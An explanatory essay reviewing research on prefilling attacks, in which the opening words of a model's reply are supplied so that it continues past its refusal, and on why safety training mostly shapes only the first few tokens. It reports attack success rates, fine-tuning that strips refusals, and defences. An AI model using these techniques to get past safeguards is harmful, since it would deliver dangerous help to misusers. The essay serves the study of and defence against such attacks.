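# What prefilling attacks and shallow safety alignment show about language models

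## What is prefilling, and what is it thought to reveal?

Prefilling means writing the first words of a language model's reply and letting the model continue from them. Developers use it to control the form of an answer. It is also one of the simplest known ways to get around a chat model's refusals. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) gives the example of a user asking for advice on a chemical attack. The model at first refuses, citing international law. But when the user repeats the request and makes the reply begin with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request, the model continues from there and gives the advice.

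The model is the same in both attempts. AI safety researchers take results like this as evidence about how safety training works. Such results are also relevant to a wider dispute about what kind of system a language model is.

### How a model produces a reply

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, units that are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling program picks one of them, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text, and so on until the reply ends. Struppek and colleagues write $x$ for the request and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of the reply. At each step the model $M$ supplies the probability

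$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens of the reply before position $t$. The first token depends on the request alone. The fiftieth depends on the request and on the forty-nine tokens that precede it.

A prefill replaces the first $k$ of these draws. Someone else fixes an opening $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and sampling starts one token later:

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

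Both expressions use the same model and the same request. Neither contains a term for who wrote the earlier tokens.

A model can be safe in ordinary use and unsafe under a prefill. Suppose a model opens its reply to some harmful request with a compliant phrase once in a thousand times, and after such an opening gives a harmful answer 60% of the time. If we ignore harmful answers that follow other openings, the chance of one in ordinary use is 0.001 × 0.6, or six in ten thousand. A tester who asks a few hundred times will probably never see one. A prefill supplies the compliant opening every time, which raises the chance to 60%. A model can therefore do very well in ordinary testing while the tester learns almost nothing about how it behaves after a compliant opening.

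Real models behave somewhat like this. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as they prefilled more tokens of a harmful reply.

### From base model to assistant

Developers begin with a base model, which they train only to predict the next token of existing text. It has no special tendency to answer questions. If a question looks like the start of an exam paper, the model may well continue with five more questions.

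Further training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample replies, often written by people for the purpose. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates replies, and training uses people's judgments of such replies to reward the better ones and make them more likely. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected, to adjust the model directly towards the preferred one. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation, needs no separate model to compute rewards. Qi and colleagues say that the safety training of current models typically mixes these methods. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its chat model Claude Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and also reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the judgments. A safety-trained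 model is one that refuses harmful requests as a result of such training.

The model still continues a single string of text, so software has to turn each conversation into one. It uses a chat template, a fixed layout that puts a marker before every message to show whose turn is beginning. In Anthropic's older text interface, the markers were visible words, "Human" before the user's messages and "Assistant" before the model's. Newer templates mostly use reserved tokens that the user never sees. The string ends with the assistant marker, and training has made the model likely to follow that marker with an assistant's reply.

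To prefill a reply, a person inserts text directly after the last assistant role marker and leaves the turn open, so that the model continues from the middle of the reply. Anthropic distinguishes this "partial-turn" prefill from a "full-turn" prefill, in which a user submits a false conversation history containing whole earlier replies that show the assistant cooperating with misuse. Only the partial-turn kind stops the model from choosing how to begin its current reply, which is where refusals normally happen.

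### What prefilling is for, and who can do it

Most uses of prefilling are routine. A program that needs an answer in JSON, a structured format for exchanging data, can start the model's response with an opening brace, which makes the model less likely to begin with a pleasantry. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for developers, recommended prefilling to skip preambles, enforce formats such as JSON and XML, and keep a character consistent in role-play. Another page of Anthropic's documentation combined a prefill with a one-token limit so that the model returned only a multiple-choice answer.

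Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers. The developers publish the model's trained parameters, so whoever runs it on their own machine controls the entire string, including the part after the assistant role marker, and can switch off any filter that a company would place around the model. Struppek and colleagues consider the weakness more serious in these models because their own training is the main safeguard left. Every open-weight model they tested gave harmful answers under some prefill.

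Commercial services differ in whether they allow prefilling, and support has changed during 2026. Kien Do, who writes for the security firm Trend Micro, reports that Anthropic removed prefilling with its Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Opus 4.6, announced on February 5, 2026, as not supporting it. According to an Anthropic migration guide, requests with a prefill also produce an error on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the later Claude Sonnet 5. On a forum run by the data company Databricks, cormierjohn posted the same kind of error for Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*.

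The restriction applies to particular models. Earlier Claude models are listed as still accepting prefills, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* still covers prefilling and its alternatives. Even on the earlier models, Anthropic did not support prefilling together with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic has also been retiring older models, including Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026.

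Anthropic seems to have removed partial-turn prefilling because of misuse, though it doesn't give that as the reason. In the system card's list of safety findings, it attributes the removal to "a change to our API" (the interface through which other companies' software reaches the model) and then calls partial-turn prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". By then, developers had a substitute for the most common legitimate use. A week before the release, Anthropic had finished testing structured outputs, a feature that holds a reply to a format the developer specifies. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable to full-turn prefills, though less so than other models.

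OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, does not offer prefilling. Do quotes an OpenAI engineer's post to developers on the company's forum. The engineer would have liked to release the feature, but said the problem was its effectiveness: "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". Do found that Amazon's Bedrock service returned an error for requests ending with an assistant message. Google's Vertex AI accepted such requests for Gemini models but rejected them for Claude Opus 4.6. Microsoft's Azure accepted them for GPT-4o, at least through the proxy Do used.

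However, a server that accepts a final assistant message doesn't necessarily let the model continue it. The server may mark the message as finished and open a new assistant turn after it. The model then reads the supplied words as an earlier message and can still choose how to begin its reply. This seems to have happened in one of Do's GPT-4o examples, where the supplied text was the beginning of a JSON object and the model started a new object instead of completing the first. If that is what happened, some of GPT-4o's apparent resistance to prefilling is due to the server.

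Removing prefilling from the interface stops outsiders from choosing how the model's response begins. It does not change the probabilities the model would assign to what follows such an opening, and the scientific question is about those probabilities. Independent researchers also cannot run the basic prefilling experiment on the newest Claude models, so public evidence relies heavily on open-weight models and older commercial ones.

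### Where the idea comes from

Struppek and colleagues credit the first demonstration to Vega and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that early open-weight models were vulnerable to simple prefills, then called "priming attacks". Earlier work on adversarial suffixes had already shown that an affirmative opening is useful to an attacker. In a suffix attack, the attacker uses an optimisation program to search for a string that, when added to the end of a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin with an affirmative phrase. A prefill supplies that phrase directly, so no search is needed. Qi and colleagues point out that suffix searches usually target the opening phrase because it is easy to optimise for.

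In 2024 Qi and colleagues described an emerging family of methods "now called prefilling attacks", and they warned that the prefill feature Anthropic then offered for Claude could be exploited in the same way. The terminology is not quite settled, and Do uses the term "sockpuppeting", after a 2026 paper by Dotsinski and Eustratiadis.

Qi and colleagues think the attack exploits what they call shallow safety alignment, which is safety training that changes the model's output probabilities mainly at the first few tokens of a reply. Deep safety alignment would let a model recover from a harmful start by switching to a refusal or a safe answer. They also think shallowness helps explain the suffix attacks and why a small amount of further training can remove a model's refusals. If they are right, a prefill is the most direct test of shallowness, because it skips the tokens where safety training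 has most of its effect and shows how the model continues from there.

### What it might show about the kind of system a model is

So far this is a claim about where in a reply the training had its effect. One might go further and infer that if a few words are enough to make an assistant help with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse, the refusal may never have been more than a habit of starting replies in a certain way.

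Three accounts of language models are relevant here. On the predictor account, a language model is best understood as a system that produces the most likely continuation of a text. On the simulator account, the model can play many characters, and the text so far determines which one it plays. On the agent account, a safety-trained model has goals of its own and treats its outputs as actions that serve them.

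Prefilling seems to offer a way to tell the agent account from the predictor account, because the prefilled text conflicts so sharply with the behaviour that training instilled. An agent with a settled aversion to helping with a chemical attack would presumably stop once it noticed it was helping, whereas a pure text predictor would presumably continue, since answers that open with "Sure, here is" seldom end in a refusal. Does a model's failure to recover favour the predictor account? And does training a model to recover move it towards the agent account, or only teach it one more pattern, in which harmful answers break off with an apology?

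Both presumptions are open to doubt. An agent might fail to stop because its training never placed it in the middle of a harmful answer, and a predictor might stop if enough of its training text contains answers that stop partway.

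## How do we know that refusal depends on the first few tokens?

The evidence comes mainly from four experiments that Qi and colleagues ran in 2024 and presented in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each with roughly seven billion parameters. Both developers published the base model and a safety-trained chat version, so anyone can compare the two and see what the training changed.

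The requests came from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. When given only the request, the base models gave harmful answers 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the time. The safety-trained versions did so 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the time.

Nearly all the refusals began with a stock phrase. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when it tested the Llama chat model on 50 requests from another benchmark. Every refusal started with "I", and 96% started with "I cannot fulfill".

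A model could open every refusal with the same phrase and still be inclined to refuse at any later point, so a stock phrase doesn't prove that safety training is shallow. Testing this requires preventing a safety-trained model from opening with the phrase, or starting the response of a model without safety training with it.

### Starting the model on a harmful answer

Qi and colleagues first kept the models from opening with a refusal phrase. They collected harmful answers to all 330 requests from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused, then prefilled each safety-trained model's reply with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer.

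For the Llama chat model, the attack success rate was 42.1% with 5 tokens supplied, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. The first five tokens, which are only a few words, account for most of the rise, and the last twenty add less than one percentage point. Much of what stops the model from answering a plain request is gone once those first few words are in place.

Refusal depends largely, though not entirely, on the first few tokens. With forty tokens of a harmful answer already written, 43% of the requests still produced nothing that GPT-4 judged harmful. Some of those replies may have been late refusals, while others may have drifted off topic or lacked substance, and the attack success rate does not separate the two. The base model also gave no harmful answer to 31.4% of the requests with no prefilled text, so we can't credit the whole 43% to safety training that affects later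 tokens.

The supplied text also came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the Llama chat model might handle a harmful opening of its own differently. Qi and colleagues also tested a method that supplies no text. It draws many samples under varied sampling settings, so the model sometimes misses its usual refusal opening by chance. The model produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the same requests, and it wrote every word of those answers itself. That figure isn't comparable with the prefill rates because it reflects repeated attempts.

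### Comparing the two versions token by token

The second experiment looked at probabilities instead of finished answers. The measure was Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and it becomes large when $P$ gives high probability to tokens that are improbable under $Q$. Here $P$ is the safety-trained model's distribution over the next token and $Q$ is the base model's. Both models read the same request $x$ and the same harmful answer up to position $k$:

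$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

An invented example shows what a shallow change looks like on this measure. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each of two positions, with these probabilities:

| Position | Token | Base model | Safety-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "I" | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| First | "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.01 |
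| Second, after "Sure" | "here" | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Second, after "Sure" | "but" | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With natural logarithms, the divergence at the first position is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.10} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx 2.22$$

and at the second it is

$$0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} \approx 0.02$$

In ordinary use, the base model begins with "Sure, here" 85.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95), and the safety-trained model does so 0.9% of the time (0.01 × 0.90). The first probability is about a hundred times the second. But if someone else writes "Sure", the safety-trained model continues with "here" 90% of the time, close to the base model's 95%. Qi and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of everything after it at one. The harmful answer then has probability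 zero, but the model is certain to complete it if someone supplies the first token.

Llama and Gemma both showed this general pattern, with much higher divergence over the first few tokens of the harmful answers than over the later ones. Lin and colleagues, among others, had recently noticed similar patterns.

This measurement is not enough on its own. A high KL divergence means that training changed the probabilities at that position, possibly for the worse. The comparison also covers all the training that turned the base model into an assistant, and safety training was only part of that. Finally, any two competent models might agree more as a text goes on, because the earlier words leave fewer sensible ways to continue. But low divergence at later tokens is not inevitable, since the Llama chat model's divergence from the base model rose considerably there when Qi and colleagues trained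 it further on examples of recovery.

### Giving a base model the opening of a refusal

The third experiment reversed the first. Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with the opening words of a refusal, though these models had not been trained to refuse. The table shows the share of the 330 requests that still received a harmful answer.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
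|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest of these openings, the Gemma base model gave fewer harmful answers than its safety-trained version did with no opening supplied (1.0% against 2.1%). The wording also matters, because almost any answer can follow an apology. Adding "but I cannot" to the apology cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 14.4% to 2.1%.

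Qi and colleagues' explanation is that text which starts by declining seldom goes on to comply, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut and get nearly all the safety that a benchmark like HEx-PHI measures by making a few opening tokens likely, without changing the rest of the model. The experiment doesn't show that real training takes this shortcut. The KL measurements are the evidence for that, and even with them Qi and colleagues say only that current models "likely" exploit it.

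When asked how to break into a house, the Llama chat model replied with 325 tokens about its programming and ethics. The length and the reasons don't show that a commitment to refusing runs through the whole reply, because the base model has no such commitment and also stays harmless once someone has written the first words of a refusal. The tendency to continue in the direction already set sustains both refusals and harmful answers, so a model's consistency after its opening is weak evidence of what it is disposed to do.

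However, the judge rated answers for harm, and an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. For example, if a base model drifted into an unrelated topic after "I cannot", its answer would count as safe.

Work by Gu and colleagues suggests that the shortcut in safety-trained models is slightly longer than a single token. They forced a model's reply to begin with a token that usually began its refusals, which for the Llama chat model is "I", and let the model generate the rest. They report that, on four safety-trained models, including the newer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, this made answers to attacks substantially less harmful while the models stayed useful for harmless requests. Many helpful replies also begin with "I". If the model continues with "I cannot" after a harmful request and "I can" after a harmless one, training must also have shaped how the model uses the request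 to choose what comes after the first token.

### Undoing the training

A little further training, or fine-tuning, can remove a model's refusals. In the fourth experiment, Qi and colleagues looked at where in the reply this happens. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers, and tested it as they went:

| Training steps | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
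| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

Each step adjusts the model's parameters once, using a batch of up to 64 examples. Six steps amount to a few passes through the 100 pairs.

The researchers recorded the loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, at every position. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next in the training example. They also recorded the size of the gradient, which determines how strongly each token changes the parameters. Both were much larger over the first few tokens. In the invented example above, the loss on "Sure" would be $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, and the loss on "here" would be about 0.1. The safety-trained model gave a low probability to the opening of the harmful answer, but not to most of what followed. The researchers then compared the fine-tuned model with the original chat model on the 330 test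 requests, and again the probabilities had changed most at the start.

Taken alone, this is a correlation. The early tokens changed most while the refusals disappeared, but the smaller changes later in the reply might have done the damage. Qi and colleagues therefore ran a test that comes closer to establishing the cause. They repeated the fine-tuning with an objective that holds the first five tokens near their original probabilities and leaves later ones almost free. It multiplies the usual gradient at each position $t$ by a weight:

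$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how tight the constraint is. The weight starts at 1, when the two models give the token the same probability, and falls as fine-tuning makes the token more probable. If a token has become about twenty times as likely as before, the weight is about 0.005 with $\beta_t = 2$, the value used for the second to fifth tokens, and training at that position has nearly stopped. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the value used from the sixth token on, the weight is still about 0.85.

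After ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples, attacks on the Llama chat model succeeded 88.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% after constrained fine-tuning. For Gemma, the rates were 81.6% and 1.9%. The models could still learn harmless tasks with the constraint. On a task that involved writing database queries, Llama scored 98.5 after constrained fine-tuning and 99.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

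I find this the most persuasive of the fine-tuning results because the constrained model still refused when asked plainly, even though it could learn almost anything about the later parts of a harmful answer. This fits the view that refusal in ordinary use depends mostly on the opening tokens. It gives no reason to think the same model would resist a prefill, which skips the tokens that the constraint protects.

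### Models with and without safety training

The fairest test of what safety training adds under a prefill is to give the same opening to a model with safety training and one without it. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Vicuna-13B as the safety-trained model and an "uncensored" relative, Wizard-Vicuna-13B, as the model without safety training, and varied the number of prefilled tokens. They concluded that safety training did not help against prefilling.

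That is a strong conclusion to draw from one pair of models. The two models may also differ in more than safety training, since the paper's list of models links the uncensored one to WizardLM-13B-Uncensored, which has a different name. The paper's results for other models are also more mixed. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions. One judge was a language model fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other was a simple rule that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

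| Model | 2 tokens supplied, model as judge | 6 tokens supplied, model as judge | 6 tokens supplied, keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 0.2% | 27.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 0.2% | 17.7% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.1% | 22.9% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.7% | 30.6% | 66.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 68.3% | 91.3% | 90.4% |
| Falcon-11B | 71.0% | 94.2% | 91.5% |

With the same six-token opening, Vicuna-13B gave harmful answers about five times as often as Llama-2-13B, according to the model judge. Two tokens were enough to get harmful answers from Vicuna but had almost no effect on either Llama-2 model. Differences in training evidently matter even when someone else writes the opening, and Vicuna is a poor stand-in for safety-trained models in general. Still, the Llama-2 models gave harmful answers much more often with six tokens than with two, as we would expect if their resistance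 depended mostly on the first few tokens.

The same paper has more direct evidence about position. Xue and colleagues put sample conversations before the harmful request. When the samples showed an assistant refusing from the first word, Vicuna-13B's rate under the six-token opening fell only from 91.3% to 86.0%, probably because an example of how to begin a refusal doesn't help much once the reply has begun. When the samples showed an assistant starting to comply and then refusing, the rate fell to 6.3%. The model may only have been copying the pattern, and with this second kind of sample many models also refused harmless requests. But Vicuna-13B could evidently refuse in the middle of a reply without any change to its parameters.

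### Newer, larger and closed models

Models newer and larger than Llama-2 and Gemma-7B have the same weakness. In a 2026 survey of 50 open-weight models, Struppek and colleagues found that attack success approached 100% for nearly all the recent large models when an attacker could try every opening in the study. Larger models generally resisted no better than smaller ones in the same family. Some reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better, with an attack success rate of 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

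These percentages assume a persistent attacker, since an attack on a request counted as successful if any of 115 prefilled attempts worked, whereas Qi and colleagues' 42.1% comes from a single kind of opening. To account for the repeated attempts, Struppek and colleagues also made the same number without a prefill. Most models held up fairly well, but an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests, so prefilling had less room to raise the rate for that model.

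The survey shows that the practical weakness persists in much larger models. But it doesn't repeat the token-by-token comparison with a base model, so its results don't show whether the weakness has the same cause as in Llama-2.

There is less evidence for closed models. The summary in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions "minor regressions in prefill" susceptibility relative to Sonnet 4.6 but gives no rate to compare with those for open-weight models. The executive summary of the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 doesn't mention prefills, though Anthropic says there that the model cooperates with misuse less than any other it tested. Outsiders can't make the KL measurement either, because it requires the probabilities from both the base model and the finished one.

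### What counts as a harmful answer

All these rates depend on automated judges, which sometimes disagree widely. For Llama-3.1-8B with six tokens supplied, Xue and colleagues measured a success rate of 73.1% with a keyword rule and 22.9% with a model judge. In the examples they examined, the model often completed the opening sentence, which only restated the request, and then stopped. The keyword rule counted such replies as successes because they contained no refusal, but the model judge didn't because they contained nothing anyone could use.

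Which judge is right depends on whether we are studying misuse, where it matters if the answer would help, or recovery, where it matters if the model refused. A harmless reply that just stops is an awkward case for studying recovery, because the model neither recovered nor did what the request asked. If both judges are roughly accurate, about half of Llama-3.1-8B's replies were of this kind, which a single attack success rate doesn't show.

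Reply length also matters. Xue and colleagues cut replies off after 65 new tokens, so their figures provide little evidence about whether models recover later. A model that began to comply but refused at the hundredth token would look the same as one that never refused.

Struppek and colleagues used stricter scoring. Two judge models read each reply without the supplied opening, so words the model had not written did not count against it. In the main results, an answer counted only if both judges rated it as strong, practical help. This deals with the empty replies. However, some reasoning models wrote harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer, and Struppek and colleagues counted those cases as successful attacks. That makes sense if the concern is what an attacker can read, but the final refusal matters more for a study of recovery.

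They also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have taken sensitive expertise. They expect most to be largely right, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That seems reasonable for the general requests they used, but they did not test highly specialised ones. Their checks on harmless problems also give some reason for caution. When a prefill made GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answer without its usual reasoning, its score on a mathematics benchmark fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every type of prefill. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing under most of them. So a model that fails to refuse can still give a worse answer than it is capable of, and how much worse varies between models.

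## Why does safety training leave later tokens almost unchanged?

The usual training objectives do not specify how far into a reply safe behaviour should extend. Supervised fine-tuning adds up the loss over every token of a sample reply, and reinforcement learning scores a reply as a whole. Qi and colleagues see this as part of the problem, because training can then change the model's behaviour wherever that is easiest. Researchers have traced the concentration of changes in the opening tokens to the examples people write, the replies that get scored, and how much a model can learn from each token.

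### The examples people write

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to continue only the beginnings of sample replies. When a request is harmful, a person writing a good reply refuses in the first sentence. As Qi and colleagues point out, it would be unnatural to write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. So the training set has many examples of what follows "I cannot" but almost none of what should follow "Sure, here is" when the request is harmful.

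Training on more refusals of the same kind doesn't fill this gap. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained two copies of the Llama-2-7B chat model for ten more passes over 256 harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary instructions. One copy saw plain refusals, while the other saw the same refusals placed after a harmful opening. When the researchers then supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 75.3% of the time on the first copy and 3.8% on the second. They scored the next 50 tokens with a keyword rule, so the higher figure may include replies that trailed off harmlessly. But the two copies had the same requests, refusals and settings, so it is hard to explain such a large difference except by the position of the refusals.

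Preference optimisation is a partial exception, because the rejected reply in a pair can be a complete harmful answer. Training then does reach the later tokens of such answers. For a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $h$, direct preference optimisation minimises

$$-\log \sigma(\beta k), \qquad k = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(r \mid x)}{\pi_0(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_0(h \mid x)}$$

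where $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage of training and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to it. This lowers the probability of the harmful answer, but it gives no example of what to write instead once the answer has begun.

Every token in the pair also shares one weight, $\sigma(-\beta k)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap $k$ grows. The opening alone can make the gap large. In the invented example of "I" and "Sure" above, the change at the first token gives $k \approx 6.8$. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.001, and training on that pair nearly stops. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls only to 0.34, and the later tokens still get a substantial update. How much this method encourages the shortcut therefore depends on $\beta$.

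### The replies that get scored

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text it is trained on, so training could in principle correct bad continuations. If the model sometimes began to comply, some of those responses would get low scores. But supervised fine-tuning has usually taught the model to open with a refusal before reinforcement learning starts, and further training makes compliant openings even rarer. Qi and colleagues note that such a model can hardly be penalized for what it would do after a different opening.

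Suppose a compliant opening has a probability of one in a million and training draws 100,000 replies to harmful requests. The chance that even one reply has that opening is about 10%, and a single one would probably not teach the model to recover. If the model returns to refusing after one such opening in a thousand, it would take a billion replies, on average, to produce one recovery that training could reward. Training usually estimates the penalty for moving away from the starting model on the same sampled replies, so the penalty doesn't cover these contexts either. The model's behavior after a compliant opening can therefore change only as a side effect of training on other contexts.

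One common method has a further difficulty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several replies to the same request and compares each score with the group's average. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out that if every reply in the group gets the same score, all the differences are zero and the scores teach nothing. When each reply is safe with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ contains both safe and unsafe replies is

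$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this is 99% when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.8% when $p$ is 0.999. Once the model reliably refuses a request, it learns almost nothing more from it, regardless of what it would do after a compliant opening.

The obvious remedy, starting some of the training replies from a harmful opening, may not work at first. By the same formula, if the model recovers once in a thousand replies, more than 99% of groups of eight will contain no recovery. Chen and colleagues found a similar failure without any prefill. When they trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models with a simple safe-or-unsafe score, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. On difficult requests, the unsafe replies stayed common and became more varied. The researchers attribute this to a term in the objective that encourages variety, which dominates when the scores give no direction.

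### What the rest of a refusal can teach

A refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, and supervised fine-tuning covers all of them. Lyu and colleagues argue that the model learns little from the later tokens because the base model can already predict them once the refusal has begun. If so, training on them does little to strengthen a general tendency to refuse at any point.

They call the property behind this autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to carry on in the direction already taken. Formally, a base model has it on a set of replies if, for every reply and every $e > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which

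$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{\le t}) > 1 - e$$

Here $e$ is the probability left for all other tokens. For any small $e$ we choose, the base model eventually gives the next token a probability of at least $1 - e$.

The rest of the argument concerns the softmax function, which turns the model's raw scores for the tokens in its vocabulary into probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly alter it. Lyu and colleagues show that the derivative of the softmax then has a norm below $\sqrt{2e}$. If $C$ is the most that the scores can respond to a change in the model's parameters, it follows that

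$$\left\| \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \right\| < C\sqrt{2e}$$

at the start of training. With $e = 0.02$ the bound is $0.2C$. The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation consist of terms like this one, so the later tokens contribute little to them. The researchers extend the result to many steps of training, provided the learning rate is low enough to limit the total change.

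Their own measurements don't meet the assumption. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each next token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. With $e = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which is too loose to be useful. The derivative of the softmax never has a norm above 0.5, however uncertain the model is, so a tighter limit of $0.5C$ holds without any assumption. The bound improves on that limit only when the next token has a probability above 87.5%.

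So the theorem doesn't explain why training was shallow in these models, though a weaker version of the idea still holds. In supervised fine-tuning, each token pushes the scores by an amount roughly proportional to one minus its probability. A token with probability 0.5 gives about half the push of one with probability 0.01. This difference is real but modest, and a reply has many more late tokens than early ones.

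Lyu and colleagues say the measurements support a "soft" version of their assumption, and that a probability of 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would express the same thing. This is a fair defence, but it changes the argument. If the other half of the probability belongs to other ways of continuing the refusal, the later tokens train the model on which wording to prefer and provide little training on whether to refuse. That can be true even if the updates are large, and a bound on their size can't establish it.

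Even if another cause were proved, the gap in the training data would still be the more basic one in supervised fine-tuning. The later tokens in that data all follow a refusal, whereas a prefill puts the model in the middle of a harmful answer.

Another of their experiments better supports the general idea of consistency. They inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal and let the model continue. By the same keyword rule, such attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B chat and Gemma-2-9B. Starting with a refusal gave little protection, so the most recent words can influence what the model writes next more than the opening does.

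### Does the training signal fade with distance?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that safety training starts to change the model's preferences throughout the reply but doesn't finish, because the training signal gets weaker later in the reply. They think this happens partly because later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient. They also argue that early tokens influence every prediction after them, so the parameters that produce them receive updates from many parts of the loss.

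The first reason is doubtful for current models. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, processes all the tokens in a training example in parallel and computes a separate loss at each position, so the gradient from the two-hundredth token passes back through the same number of layers as the gradient from the first.

The two explanations also make different predictions about a refusal that begins unexpectedly at the two-hundredth token of a harmful answer. Training on that token should change the model a lot if predictability is what matters, because the model gave the token a low probability, but only a little if distance is what matters. Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening works, which favours the predictability explanation, at least over the first few dozen tokens.

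To find where learning was incomplete, Bach and colleagues counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. In harmful contexts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and other structural tokens. These counts are hard to interpret because probabilities sum to one, so any two models that differ will have some base-favoured tokens, and because the count was highest at the opening, where safety training had changed the model most. The researchers attribute the early ones to competition between old and new preferences and the later ones to a weak signal, but the count alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

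Their intervention is more informative. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating text, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured, in proportion to the difference between the two models. The attack success rate with a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general benchmarks moved by no more than a point or two. This suggests that safety training had made safe continuations slightly more likely even after a harmful opening, and that amplifying this effect was enough to produce them. But the intervention was drastic. KL divergence from the base model normally fell from about 1.8 to 0.5 over the reply, whereas with the intervention it fell from 10 to 6. Some of the answers scored as safe may have been poor text rather than refusals.

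### Is shallow training the best solution?

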